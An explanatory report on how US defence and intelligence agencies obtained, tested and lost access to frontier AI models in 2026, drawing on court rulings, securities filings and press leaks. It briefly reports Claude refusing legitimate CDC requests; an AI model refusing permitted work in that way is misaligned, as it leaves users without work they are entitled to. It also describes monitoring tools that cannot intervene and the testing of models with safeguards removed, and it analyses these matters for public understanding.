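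The notice is also weak evidence that anyone is using the model yet. The department agreed around December 2025 to put Grok on GenAI.mil and took roughly eight months to do so. A system with many users may still be lightly used. In May the department reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and had entered "tens of millions" of prompts. That is an average of fewer than 80 prompts per person, or at most about four a week. The notice gave no such figures for the classified networks.

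An announcement can also go out of date. Cyber Command is building systems that let its operators switch between models from any supplier, and its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, told Axios that operators might even want an open-source Chinese model. Once such a system is running, a unit could switch to another company's model for a particular job without signing a new contract or announcing the change.

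## Court records and securities filings

Companies and officials choose what to announce, but they have less choice about what to disclose in court or when a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic sued the Department of Defense in March 2026 and went public that November. The court record in particular contains details of Anthropic's government work that neither side had announced.

### Why these records are worth more than press releases

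A sworn declaration, a written statement that serves as testimony, goes through checks that press releases don't. A witness who knowingly lies in a declaration can go to prison for up to five years. The opposing side can read and contest the declaration, and the judge then publishes reasons for the ruling, which usually show which facts both sides accept.

A company that offers shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the statement contains a serious error or omission, buyers can sue the company for their losses without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company therefore has a reason to disclose bad news there that it would leave out of an announcement.

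Court records still leave out much secret information. Judges can seal classified information and trade secrets, so the public gets a redacted copy or nothing. The government can also claim the state-secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose release would harm national security and sometimes ends the case. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted 6–5 to dismiss a suit on this ground. Five men had alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, helped the CIA fly them to secret interrogations. Courts usually dismiss suits over secret espionage contracts even earlier, following an 1876 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hear a claim for a Civil War spy's unpaid wages.

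An SEC rule forbids companies from including classified information in a registration statement. A developer could therefore have a secret contract with the CIA that does not appear in any of its filings, even if every filing is truthful.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest official account of how Anthropic and the department fell out. In autumn 2025 they were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human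 decision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, given how grave a mistake would be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still dangerous. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

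The department held that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it still refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies needed for national defence.

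Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline is a small sign that Claude was widely used, since a product with few users would probably not need six months to remove.

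### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two laws that companies must challenge in different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The definition of a supply-chain risk in the California case covers sabotage by an "adversary". The definition in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so it is easier to apply to an American company that nobody accuses of working for a foreign power.

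| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, a panel of three appeals judges |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: finds the measures unlawful | 25 September: upholds the designation, 2–1 |
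| Next step | | 13 October: Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

The early rulings went in opposite directions. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* contrasts Lin's 43 pages of criticism in March with the four pages in which the appeals judges sided with the government. The appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. The designation under the second law stayed in force, so the department kept removing Claude from its systems. In September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, although the NSA had reportedly been using the company's Mythos model in April, after the designation.

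### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing that the Fifth Amendment required. She also found that the designation did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

Her evidence was mostly the government's own conduct. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential. Just after the designation, the department was still negotiating with Anthropic and wrote that "we are very close here".

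The government had mainly argued in the memorandum that Anthropic could access its model through a back door after delivery. It dropped this argument in court and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It still argued that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government may not punish a company for criticising it, but noted that the department remains free to choose another supplier.

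### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary with the docket, says the judges considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says they also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

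The judges' questions in May suggest how the argument works. Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The customer can't inspect the model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, so it has to rely on the good faith of the supplier that trained it. On this view a customer who no longer trusts the supplier has a security problem even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition.

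The problem the majority described is real, but it applies to every frontier developer, since they all train their own models and none can fully explain how the models work. It doesn't explain why the department treated Anthropic as a danger but signed a deal with OpenAI for classified networks on the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. Lin's explanation fits the order of events better. The majority may still be right about the law, which gives the secretary wide discretion, and a court can uphold a decision without finding that the official's motives were good.

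In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the court had not decided, and the designation was still in effect.

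If the ruling survives, officials will be able to remove any developer's model from military systems on the grounds that they no longer trust the developer. Clearinghouse's docket shows that by mid-March several technology industry groups had asked to file briefs in the case, as had employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

### What the sworn declarations revealed

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her ruling that American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The defence department has used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, since March 2025, three months before Anthropic announced it. Lin's account of the company's government work draws on declarations by Anthropic's staff, and she lists the facts as undisputed unless she notes otherwise.

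The terms for military users were also fairly permissive. By January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. The terms do not show that anyone used these permissions, and this part of the ruling does not mention an intelligence agency. But a company has little reason to write such terms unless its customers include agencies that do this work, so the terms are much better evidence of an intelligence tie than the vague wording of the 2025 contract notices.

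The ruling also discloses that Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, which the department granted after 18 months of vetting. Because the department granted it before the dispute escalated in February 2026, the vetting must have begun by August 2024, before Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would offer Claude to intelligence agencies. By then, an agency or cleared contractor must already have sponsored Anthropic for classified work.

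The most important disclosure is that Anthropic cannot directly see how the department uses Claude Gov and has no technical means of enforcing the two exceptions. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot intervene. The judge called the exceptions "a purely contractual limit". The only obstacle to a user breaking them would be any tendency to refuse that the model had acquired in training.

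Anthropic had an interest in proving that it could not reach Claude on the classified system, because a supplier without access to its product can't sabotage it. But the lack of access is awkward for a company that advertises its safeguards, and the government conceded the point even though it had based its case on an alleged back door. This makes the evidence unusually strong for public evidence about a classified system. The lack of access also explains why Amodei could not say whether the military had used Claude in the strike on the school in Minab.

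Government lawyers found one example of Anthropic's restrictions interfering with an agency's work. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous diseases. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

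The evidence on financial losses is less solid. Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The department had committed only about $2 million under the 2025 agreement, so nearly all of the loss would come from other customers, such as defence contractors afraid to deal with a blacklisted company. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking for emergency relief. There is no sign of such losses in its later results. Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier.

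### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its filing months before the filing became public in October. The company amended it until the day before the SEC cleared it on 18 November. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, which comes to about $79 billion before fees.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of threats to the business in a filing of roughly 300 pages. The length is partly self-protection, because investors can sue over a danger the company left out but can hardly sue over an unnecessary warning. A general warning about politics is therefore poor evidence that the company expects trouble. Specific warnings are more useful. Anthropic warns in the filing that the fight with the department could cause "significant reputational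 harm" however the courts rule, and that customers may delay buying or ask for extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

Anthropic's IPO filing also warns that the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The company is telling investors, at legal risk if it misleads them, that speaking about safety may cost it money. This gives shareholders a reason to want Anthropic to soften what it says, though it doesn't show that Anthropic has done so.

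Investors knew that the designation was in force and that the rehearing was undecided, but they do not seem to have been put off. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, describes a plan to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, the company and its selling shareholders sold 980 million at $83, raising a third more than the planned sale would have raised at the middle of its price range.

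The amendment is also relevant to the foreign-ownership review that comes with a facility clearance. A single special share gives a company run by Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on everything except the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects. The stock held mainly by "strategic business partners" has no vote. A foreign fund could therefore own a valuable stake without being able to outvote the founders. The fund might not be named either, since companies have to list only the holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. The structure makes formal foreign control unlikely, but an investor without votes can still have influence if the company will need its money again.

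### Materiality

Companies have to tell investors only what is "material". In 1976 the Supreme Court defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider important. Under a later ruling, companies must weigh both how likely a possible future event is and how much it would matter.

By that test, the department's money hardly counts. Even at its ceiling, the 2025 agreement would bring in $100 million a year, about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. The filing can still discuss the department at length because the government has the power to harm the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance each year of an official order that costs Anthropic $10 billion in sales. The expected loss is $500 million a year, five times the most that the agreement could bring in. The order in June that led Anthropic to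 switch off two models for all its customers shows that the danger is real. Afterward, the technology analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that he expected the two sides to make up within days "and then in six weeks it'll happen again".

Accounting rules set a clearer threshold for customers by requiring a company to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue. The whole federal government counts as one customer, so at Anthropic's current revenue pace, federal agencies could together spend almost $6.8 billion a year on Claude before the rule applied.

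Larger companies can leave much larger sales undisclosed. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so its threshold for reporting a major customer was around $35 billion. Its accounts group sales by line of business, such as advertising and cloud computing, so a sale of Gemini to an intelligence agency would be included in the cloud total and not listed separately. Microsoft also reports by line of business. Its annual reports have warned for years that government contracts bring audits and can end early, but the warning covers all government customers, from school districts to the CIA.

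SpaceX, the parent of xAI, sells rocket launches and satellites to the military, so even an exact figure for its government revenue would not show what the government pays for Grok. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, SpaceX's registration statement disclosed Anthropic's largest known contract, a deal for computing power, before Anthropic had published a filing of its own. The filings of a developer's suppliers and partners are therefore also worth reading for signs of its ties.

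Shareholders and citizens need to know different things about these ties. The amendment that allowed OpenAI's engineers to join military units added only one dollar of committed money, so it hardly mattered to shareholders. Citizens might want to know which units the engineers joined and what they helped the model do, but no securities rule requires a company to disclose this.

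## Press reports and leaks: the NSA's use of Claude Mythos

People who spoke to reporters, nearly all of them anonymously, revealed that the NSA was using Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No disclosure rule made Anthropic or the agency reveal this. Several news organisations added details between April and August 2026, so readers can check the early accounts against the later ones and see how much the government ever confirmed.

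### April: the first report

On 16 April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) described talks about using Mythos Preview, the first version of the model, in the federal government. The Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the model with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

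On 19 April Axios reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was already using Mythos Preview. One of the sources said that other parts of the department were using it too. Axios could not establish what the NSA was doing with the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond. The NSA's British counterparts had said openly that they had access.

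Officially, however, the designation was still in force that day, because an appeals court had refused 11 days earlier to suspend it, and the department was still defending it in court. The NSA published several notices on AI and security that spring, including guidance on AI agents on 30 April, but none had Mythos in its title.

News of the NSA's use of Claude Mythos leaked to Axios within 19 days of Anthropic releasing Mythos Preview in April. By contrast, anyone could look up OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command, but it attracted almost no attention for five months.

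### May: a classified contract

The New York Times, citing an unspecified number of US officials, reported on 23 May that Wiles had authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the designation. The article, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), said that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract for the NSA. The contract would bar use of the model on Americans' data and left out the "any lawful use" wording that the department had demanded from Anthropic.

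If the officials described it correctly, the White House accepted a limit close to one the department had treated as intolerable in February. They gave the plausible reason that the law already forbids the NSA and the CIA to gather intelligence inside the United States and restricts what they may collect on Americans abroad, so the agencies gave up little by agreeing. The White House wanted other companies to sign similar contracts. The article did not mention Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons.

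Nobody confirmed any of this on the record. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business declined to comment because the work was classified, and the NSA also declined. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, attacked "selectively sourced, unverified claims", but his statement as quoted did not dispute any particular fact. The department's notice of agreements for classified networks, published earlier that month, did not list Anthropic.

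A signed contract might never appear in a public database, partly because it would be classified. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has also said that the agency uses "other transaction" authority for its highest-priority work, according to AFCEA, a professional association for military communications and intelligence. The developers' 2025 defence agreements were made under the same authority.

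The article also supports OpenAI's assurance about the NSA, at least up to May. It said that OpenAI's defence contract did not cover the agency and that OpenAI and the NSA would need a separate deal.

### June: engineers inside the agency

On 4 June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA. They were there to help staff use Mythos and adapt it for specialised purposes, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, wrote that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the arrangement, who expected the model to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the report, and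 Anthropic did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

Public documents at the time described the NSA as an evaluator of frontier models, a role that a new executive order had just given its director. An agency that only wanted to measure a model's hacking ability would need little help from the developer and would have less reason to have the model adapted to its own work. If the two sources were right, the engineers' involvement is therefore good evidence that the NSA was using the model as well as testing it.

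### June: the shutdown and the partial reversal

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public, with extra safeguards that officials feared users could get around. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer that evening and announced the order itself. An unnamed US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, an entry in a database of government measures, cites Anthropic's statement as its source and labels it "non-official".

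By 23 June, the press had reported that the order had affected the NSA. Defense One cited two anonymous people, one of whom said that some analysts had learned on Friday 19 June that they would lose Mythos. Anthropic had announced a complete shutdown a week before that. The analysts may have had the model under a separate arrangement that lasted longer, or the agency may have been slow to tell them. The second person thought that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions.

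On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Bloomberg saw the letter, and a department spokesman and Anthropic both commented on the record (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved users as American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. One anonymous source said there were more than 100 of them (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government did not disclose how it would choose them.

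Neither Anthropic's statement nor the press accounts of the letter mentioned the NSA. In August, Defense One wrote that parts of the agency had lost access "temporarily" and that the administration had since lifted the restrictions, but did not say when the NSA regained access.

### August: the "experimental" use and Kosiba's remarks

The New York Times published the fullest account on 16 August, in an article that also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Current and former officials said the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the defences of US military networks and looking for weaknesses in foreign ones. The department did not allow the use of Claude for intelligence analysis or writing code.

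In July the Air Force had told its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September. The Times also saw a copy of a later message to the contractors suspending that instruction. A Pentagon official said that the suspension was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic across the department was absolute. That statement is hard to reconcile with the use of Mythos by the NSA, which is part of the department. Perhaps the official did not count an experiment, or did not want to discuss the exception.

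Kosiba said publicly on 27 August that the NSA wanted "access to all the models", the same day a California judge found some of the government's measures against Anthropic unlawful. Unlike the earlier reports, his remark came from a named official with direct knowledge. It is still poor evidence about Mythos, because an official whose agency had no access to the model would be at least as likely to say the same thing.

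Defense One's article on the NSA official's remarks also describes the agency's experimental use of Mythos, and a hurried reader could attribute that description to him. According to an editor's note, Defense One added it from the Times when it updated the story, and the Times's sources were anonymous officials.

### What the interruption shows about dependence

The NSA lost access because of an order that targeted foreign users. An agency that uses a company's model can therefore lose access when any other part of government interrupts the company's business.

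Officials had argued that losing Mythos would make it much harder to find and fix flaws in the military's own systems. A recently departed senior official told the Times that ending its use would have been "unilateral disarmament", and another former official said that "panic set in" when the department realised that it had barred itself from the model. Pentagon officials said in August that they had replaced Claude Gov on close to 100% of the systems that had used it, which took about five months. The department could evidently replace an ordinary Claude model fairly quickly, but the NSA needed an exception to keep Mythos.

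Computer chips explain part of the difference. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the agencies' classified networks lacked, while Mythos could also run on the previous generation. The Times reported in May that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for chips and the buildings to house them. Congress still had to approve the money, and construction would take longer, so officials were moving $800 million from elsewhere in the meantime. The NSA's dependence on Anthropic should weaken as the new chips arrive and as other developers release models with similar abilities.

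In May, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told a Times reporter that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely so heavily on one supplier.

Anthropic's dependence had little to do with the NSA's money. A single letter forced it to withdraw two products from customers worldwide, weeks after it had filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic objected publicly but complied at once. Its co-founder Tom Brown then met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Having the NSA as a user did not protect the company from the order. It may have helped shorten the ban, but the businesses that lost the model also had reasons to press for its return.

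OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model under pressure from the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

It is unclear how much of the NSA's work stopped during the interruption. Defense One wrote only that the loss "could disrupt" some of it, and none of these reports identified a project that the agency abandoned or delayed. The interruption was also a limited test of the agency's reliance on Mythos, because it lasted only two weeks and some staff may have kept access to an older version.

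### How far to trust the leaks

Many of the people who might have leaked the story had something to gain from it. Evidence that the military was still using Anthropic's models helped the company in court, because it made the designation look insincere. Axios wrote in April that some officials just wanted the dispute to end so that they could use the tools. The May article, which described spy agencies as short of chips, appeared when Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion. Pentagon officials, by contrast, had reason to exaggerate how completely they had removed Anthropic.

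A leak from a source with a motive can still be true, but the motive affects which details the source is likely to exaggerate. An official who wants an exception for the NSA will tend to overstate how valuable Mythos is. Inventing the agency's use of it would be much riskier, since the reporter could check with others who would know. The department declined to comment, which is also weak evidence that the NSA was using Mythos, since a truthful denial in April would have helped the department's lawyers.

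Repetition made the April report look better supported than it was. Reuters, in a story that ran as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), credited Axios and said that it could not immediately verify the claim. Others were less careful:

- Kanchwala (2026), in *US' NSA Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, wrote that "a third source" had described wider use in the department. Axios had mentioned only two sources in all.
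- eWeek's *NSA Reportedly Uses Anthropic’s Mythos AI Despite ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Designation* said that the NSA was scanning its own systems. Axios had said this about other users and called the NSA's use unclear.
- OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-generated entry on an intergovernmental organisation's website, stated as fact that the NSA was using the model.
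- Axios itself stated the NSA's use as plain fact two days after its first report, in an article about a civilian agency that lacked access.

Counting repeated reports as independent evidence can greatly inflate a reader's estimate. The NSA's absence from Anthropic's published list of 12 early users would have lowered a starting probability of 50% to 41%. If Axios was ten times as likely to publish its report when the NSA had the model as when it did not (an invented figure), the report would then raise the odds from 0.7:1 to 7:1, or 88%. Reuters, eWeek and the OECD entry had no sources of their own, so they should leave the odds at 7:1. A reader who counted them as three more reports of the same strength would arrive at 7,000:1.

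The same thing happened to the Financial Times report in June. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, presented operations against China and Iran as already under way, but the article said only that Mythos *could* help break into networks there.

Errors about secret work are also hard to correct, even when the source is named. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The Economist repeated the remark. Its defence editor then posted on X that, according to a US official, Warner had misunderstood and the director had been describing an authorised test of internal networks. An official also told the Associated Press that the model had found flaws within hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic's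 Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) pointed out that finding flaws is different from exploiting them.

The officials' version is more believable, because a test is the obvious setting for such a result and Warner was recalling a conversation. But officials had a reason to play down weaknesses in classified systems, and outsiders cannot check the test results. Press coverage also did not fully reflect the correction. Tom's Hardware mentioned the test in a headline but still wrote that Mythos had reportedly breached almost all of the NSA's classified systems, a narrower claim than Warner's.

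### Which claims later reports supported

| Claim | First report | Later support | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA was using Mythos | 19 April, two anonymous sources | Reports in May, June and August | Which teams used it, and whether they still do |
| Other parts of the department were using it | 19 April, one anonymous source | Little | How widely, if at all |
| A classified contract protected Americans' data | 23 May, officials | Defense One mentioned "carveouts" in August | Whether anyone signed it, and its final wording |
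| Engineers worked inside the NSA | 4 June, two anonymous sources | None from a clearly separate source | Whether they took part in live operations |
| Parts of the NSA lost access | By 23 June, a US official's account to The Economist's defence editor, then two anonymous sources | Defense One again in August | When they regained it |

The NSA almost certainly used Mythos. The reports that it lost access are especially good support for Axios's first story, because they imply that it previously had access. Warner's remark also helps, whatever he misunderstood, because he is a named senator who attributed to the NSA's director an account of Mythos being used on classified American systems. The five reports should count for less than five independent ones, since few people would know about the arrangement and the sources may overlap.

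How the NSA used the model is less certain. The Financial Times's sources spoke of offensive operations. Two months later, the Times's officials described experiments and tests. The second description fits the evidence better, because neither newspaper's sources established that the NSA had used Mythos in a real operation. Both accounts could also be true if the NSA's work changed over the summer.

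Officials quickly confirmed only the events that Anthropic's ordinary customers could see. A US official acknowledged the June order within a day, and the Commerce Department commented on the partial reversal just as quickly. Four months after Axios's first report, the NSA had not publicly confirmed that it used Mythos. The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but did not make clear whether this included the NSA's experiments.

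## Intelligence agencies as testers of AI models

The NSA is a customer, and the executive order of June 2026 also gave its director an official role in judging models like Mythos. Testing leaves fewer public records than a purchase because it may involve no payment.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

Before the order, the government's main tester was CAISI, a civilian unit of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and gave it new tasks, including unclassified evaluations, according to a hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026).

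CAISI cannot order a company to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed in May 2026. All four main American frontier developers therefore have an agreement, so outsiders cannot use the agreements to tell which of them are closest to the intelligence agencies.

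*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, states that the government can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. An ordinary model might refuse to help break into a power company's network, so testing it would show how well it refuses, but not how much damage it could do if someone stole it or got around the refusals. A version with fewer safeguards would also be useful to an agency that breaks into foreign networks, so the limits on what testers may do with it are important.

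The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators can come from across the government, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists convened by CAISI. The NSA was a founding member of the taskforce in November 2024. NSA staff could therefore have examined models through CAISI long before the executive order, and no procurement record would show it. NIST did not name the agencies that took part in any particular test.

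By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST did not say how many it had published, but at least four reports are public. Two, from late 2024, describe tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the institute carried out with its British counterpart. The other two, from September 2025 and May 2026, cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even if there are eight public reports, CAISI kept about 80% of its results private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

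### The deleted announcement

The Commerce Department announced the three new agreements on 5 May 2026. Six days later, Reuters found that the link to the announcement led to an error message and then to CAISI's general website. Rozen (2026) reports in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

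A month later, a person familiar with the matter said in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) that CAISI had been told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its executive order. This is plausible, because the order gave the leading role in testing to other agencies and did not mention CAISI. The deletion hid very little, since news organisations had already reported the agreements and the text survives. The deletion is therefore better evidence of a dispute inside the government than of a secret in the agreements.

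### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified test and a voluntary framework.

The classified test, which the order calls a "benchmarking process", determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray stressed in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body like NIST. The order mentions NIST's director only as a channel for consulting the commerce secretary.

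Under the voluntary framework, a developer can do three things:

- It can ask the government whether a model still under development would be covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- It can work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

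The order's wording allows the public to wait longer than 30 days, though many press accounts described the 30 days as a period before *public* release. If a developer gave the government a finished model on 1 March and used the full 30 days, the trusted partners would get it on 31 March, and the public would get it only after the partners had had time to use it. An earlier draft had a 90-day period. A source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. Sacks said that developers could now comply without delaying their releases, which would be true for a developer that needs a month for its own final checks anyway.

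The order also provides that nothing in its section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or advance approval for a new model. This stops officials from citing the order as authority for a licensing system, but not from restricting a model under another law.

### What a developer can refuse

| Step | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|
| The NSA's director labels a model "covered" | No |
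| The developer asks about an unfinished model | Yes |
| The government gets up to 30 days' access | Yes |
| The government helps to choose the first outside users | Yes |
| The Commerce Department restricts a model under export-control law | No |

Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, summing up the order: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order attaches no legal penalty to the label, and the NSA would have trouble testing an unreleased model without its developer's help. Once a model is on sale, though, the agency can test it like any other customer.

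Within days, the event in the last row of the table made the voluntary steps look less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The department relied on export-control powers that it had not previously used to control access to a model. It lifted all the controls on 30 June.

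That same month, OpenAI limited its next model to government-approved users at the White House's request. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews under the order "nominally voluntary". That seems right for the largest developers, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose two products in an evening has a strong reason to agree to a request, even one with no legal force.

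### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and then declined to publish it. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmark but not the framework itself. An official said that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

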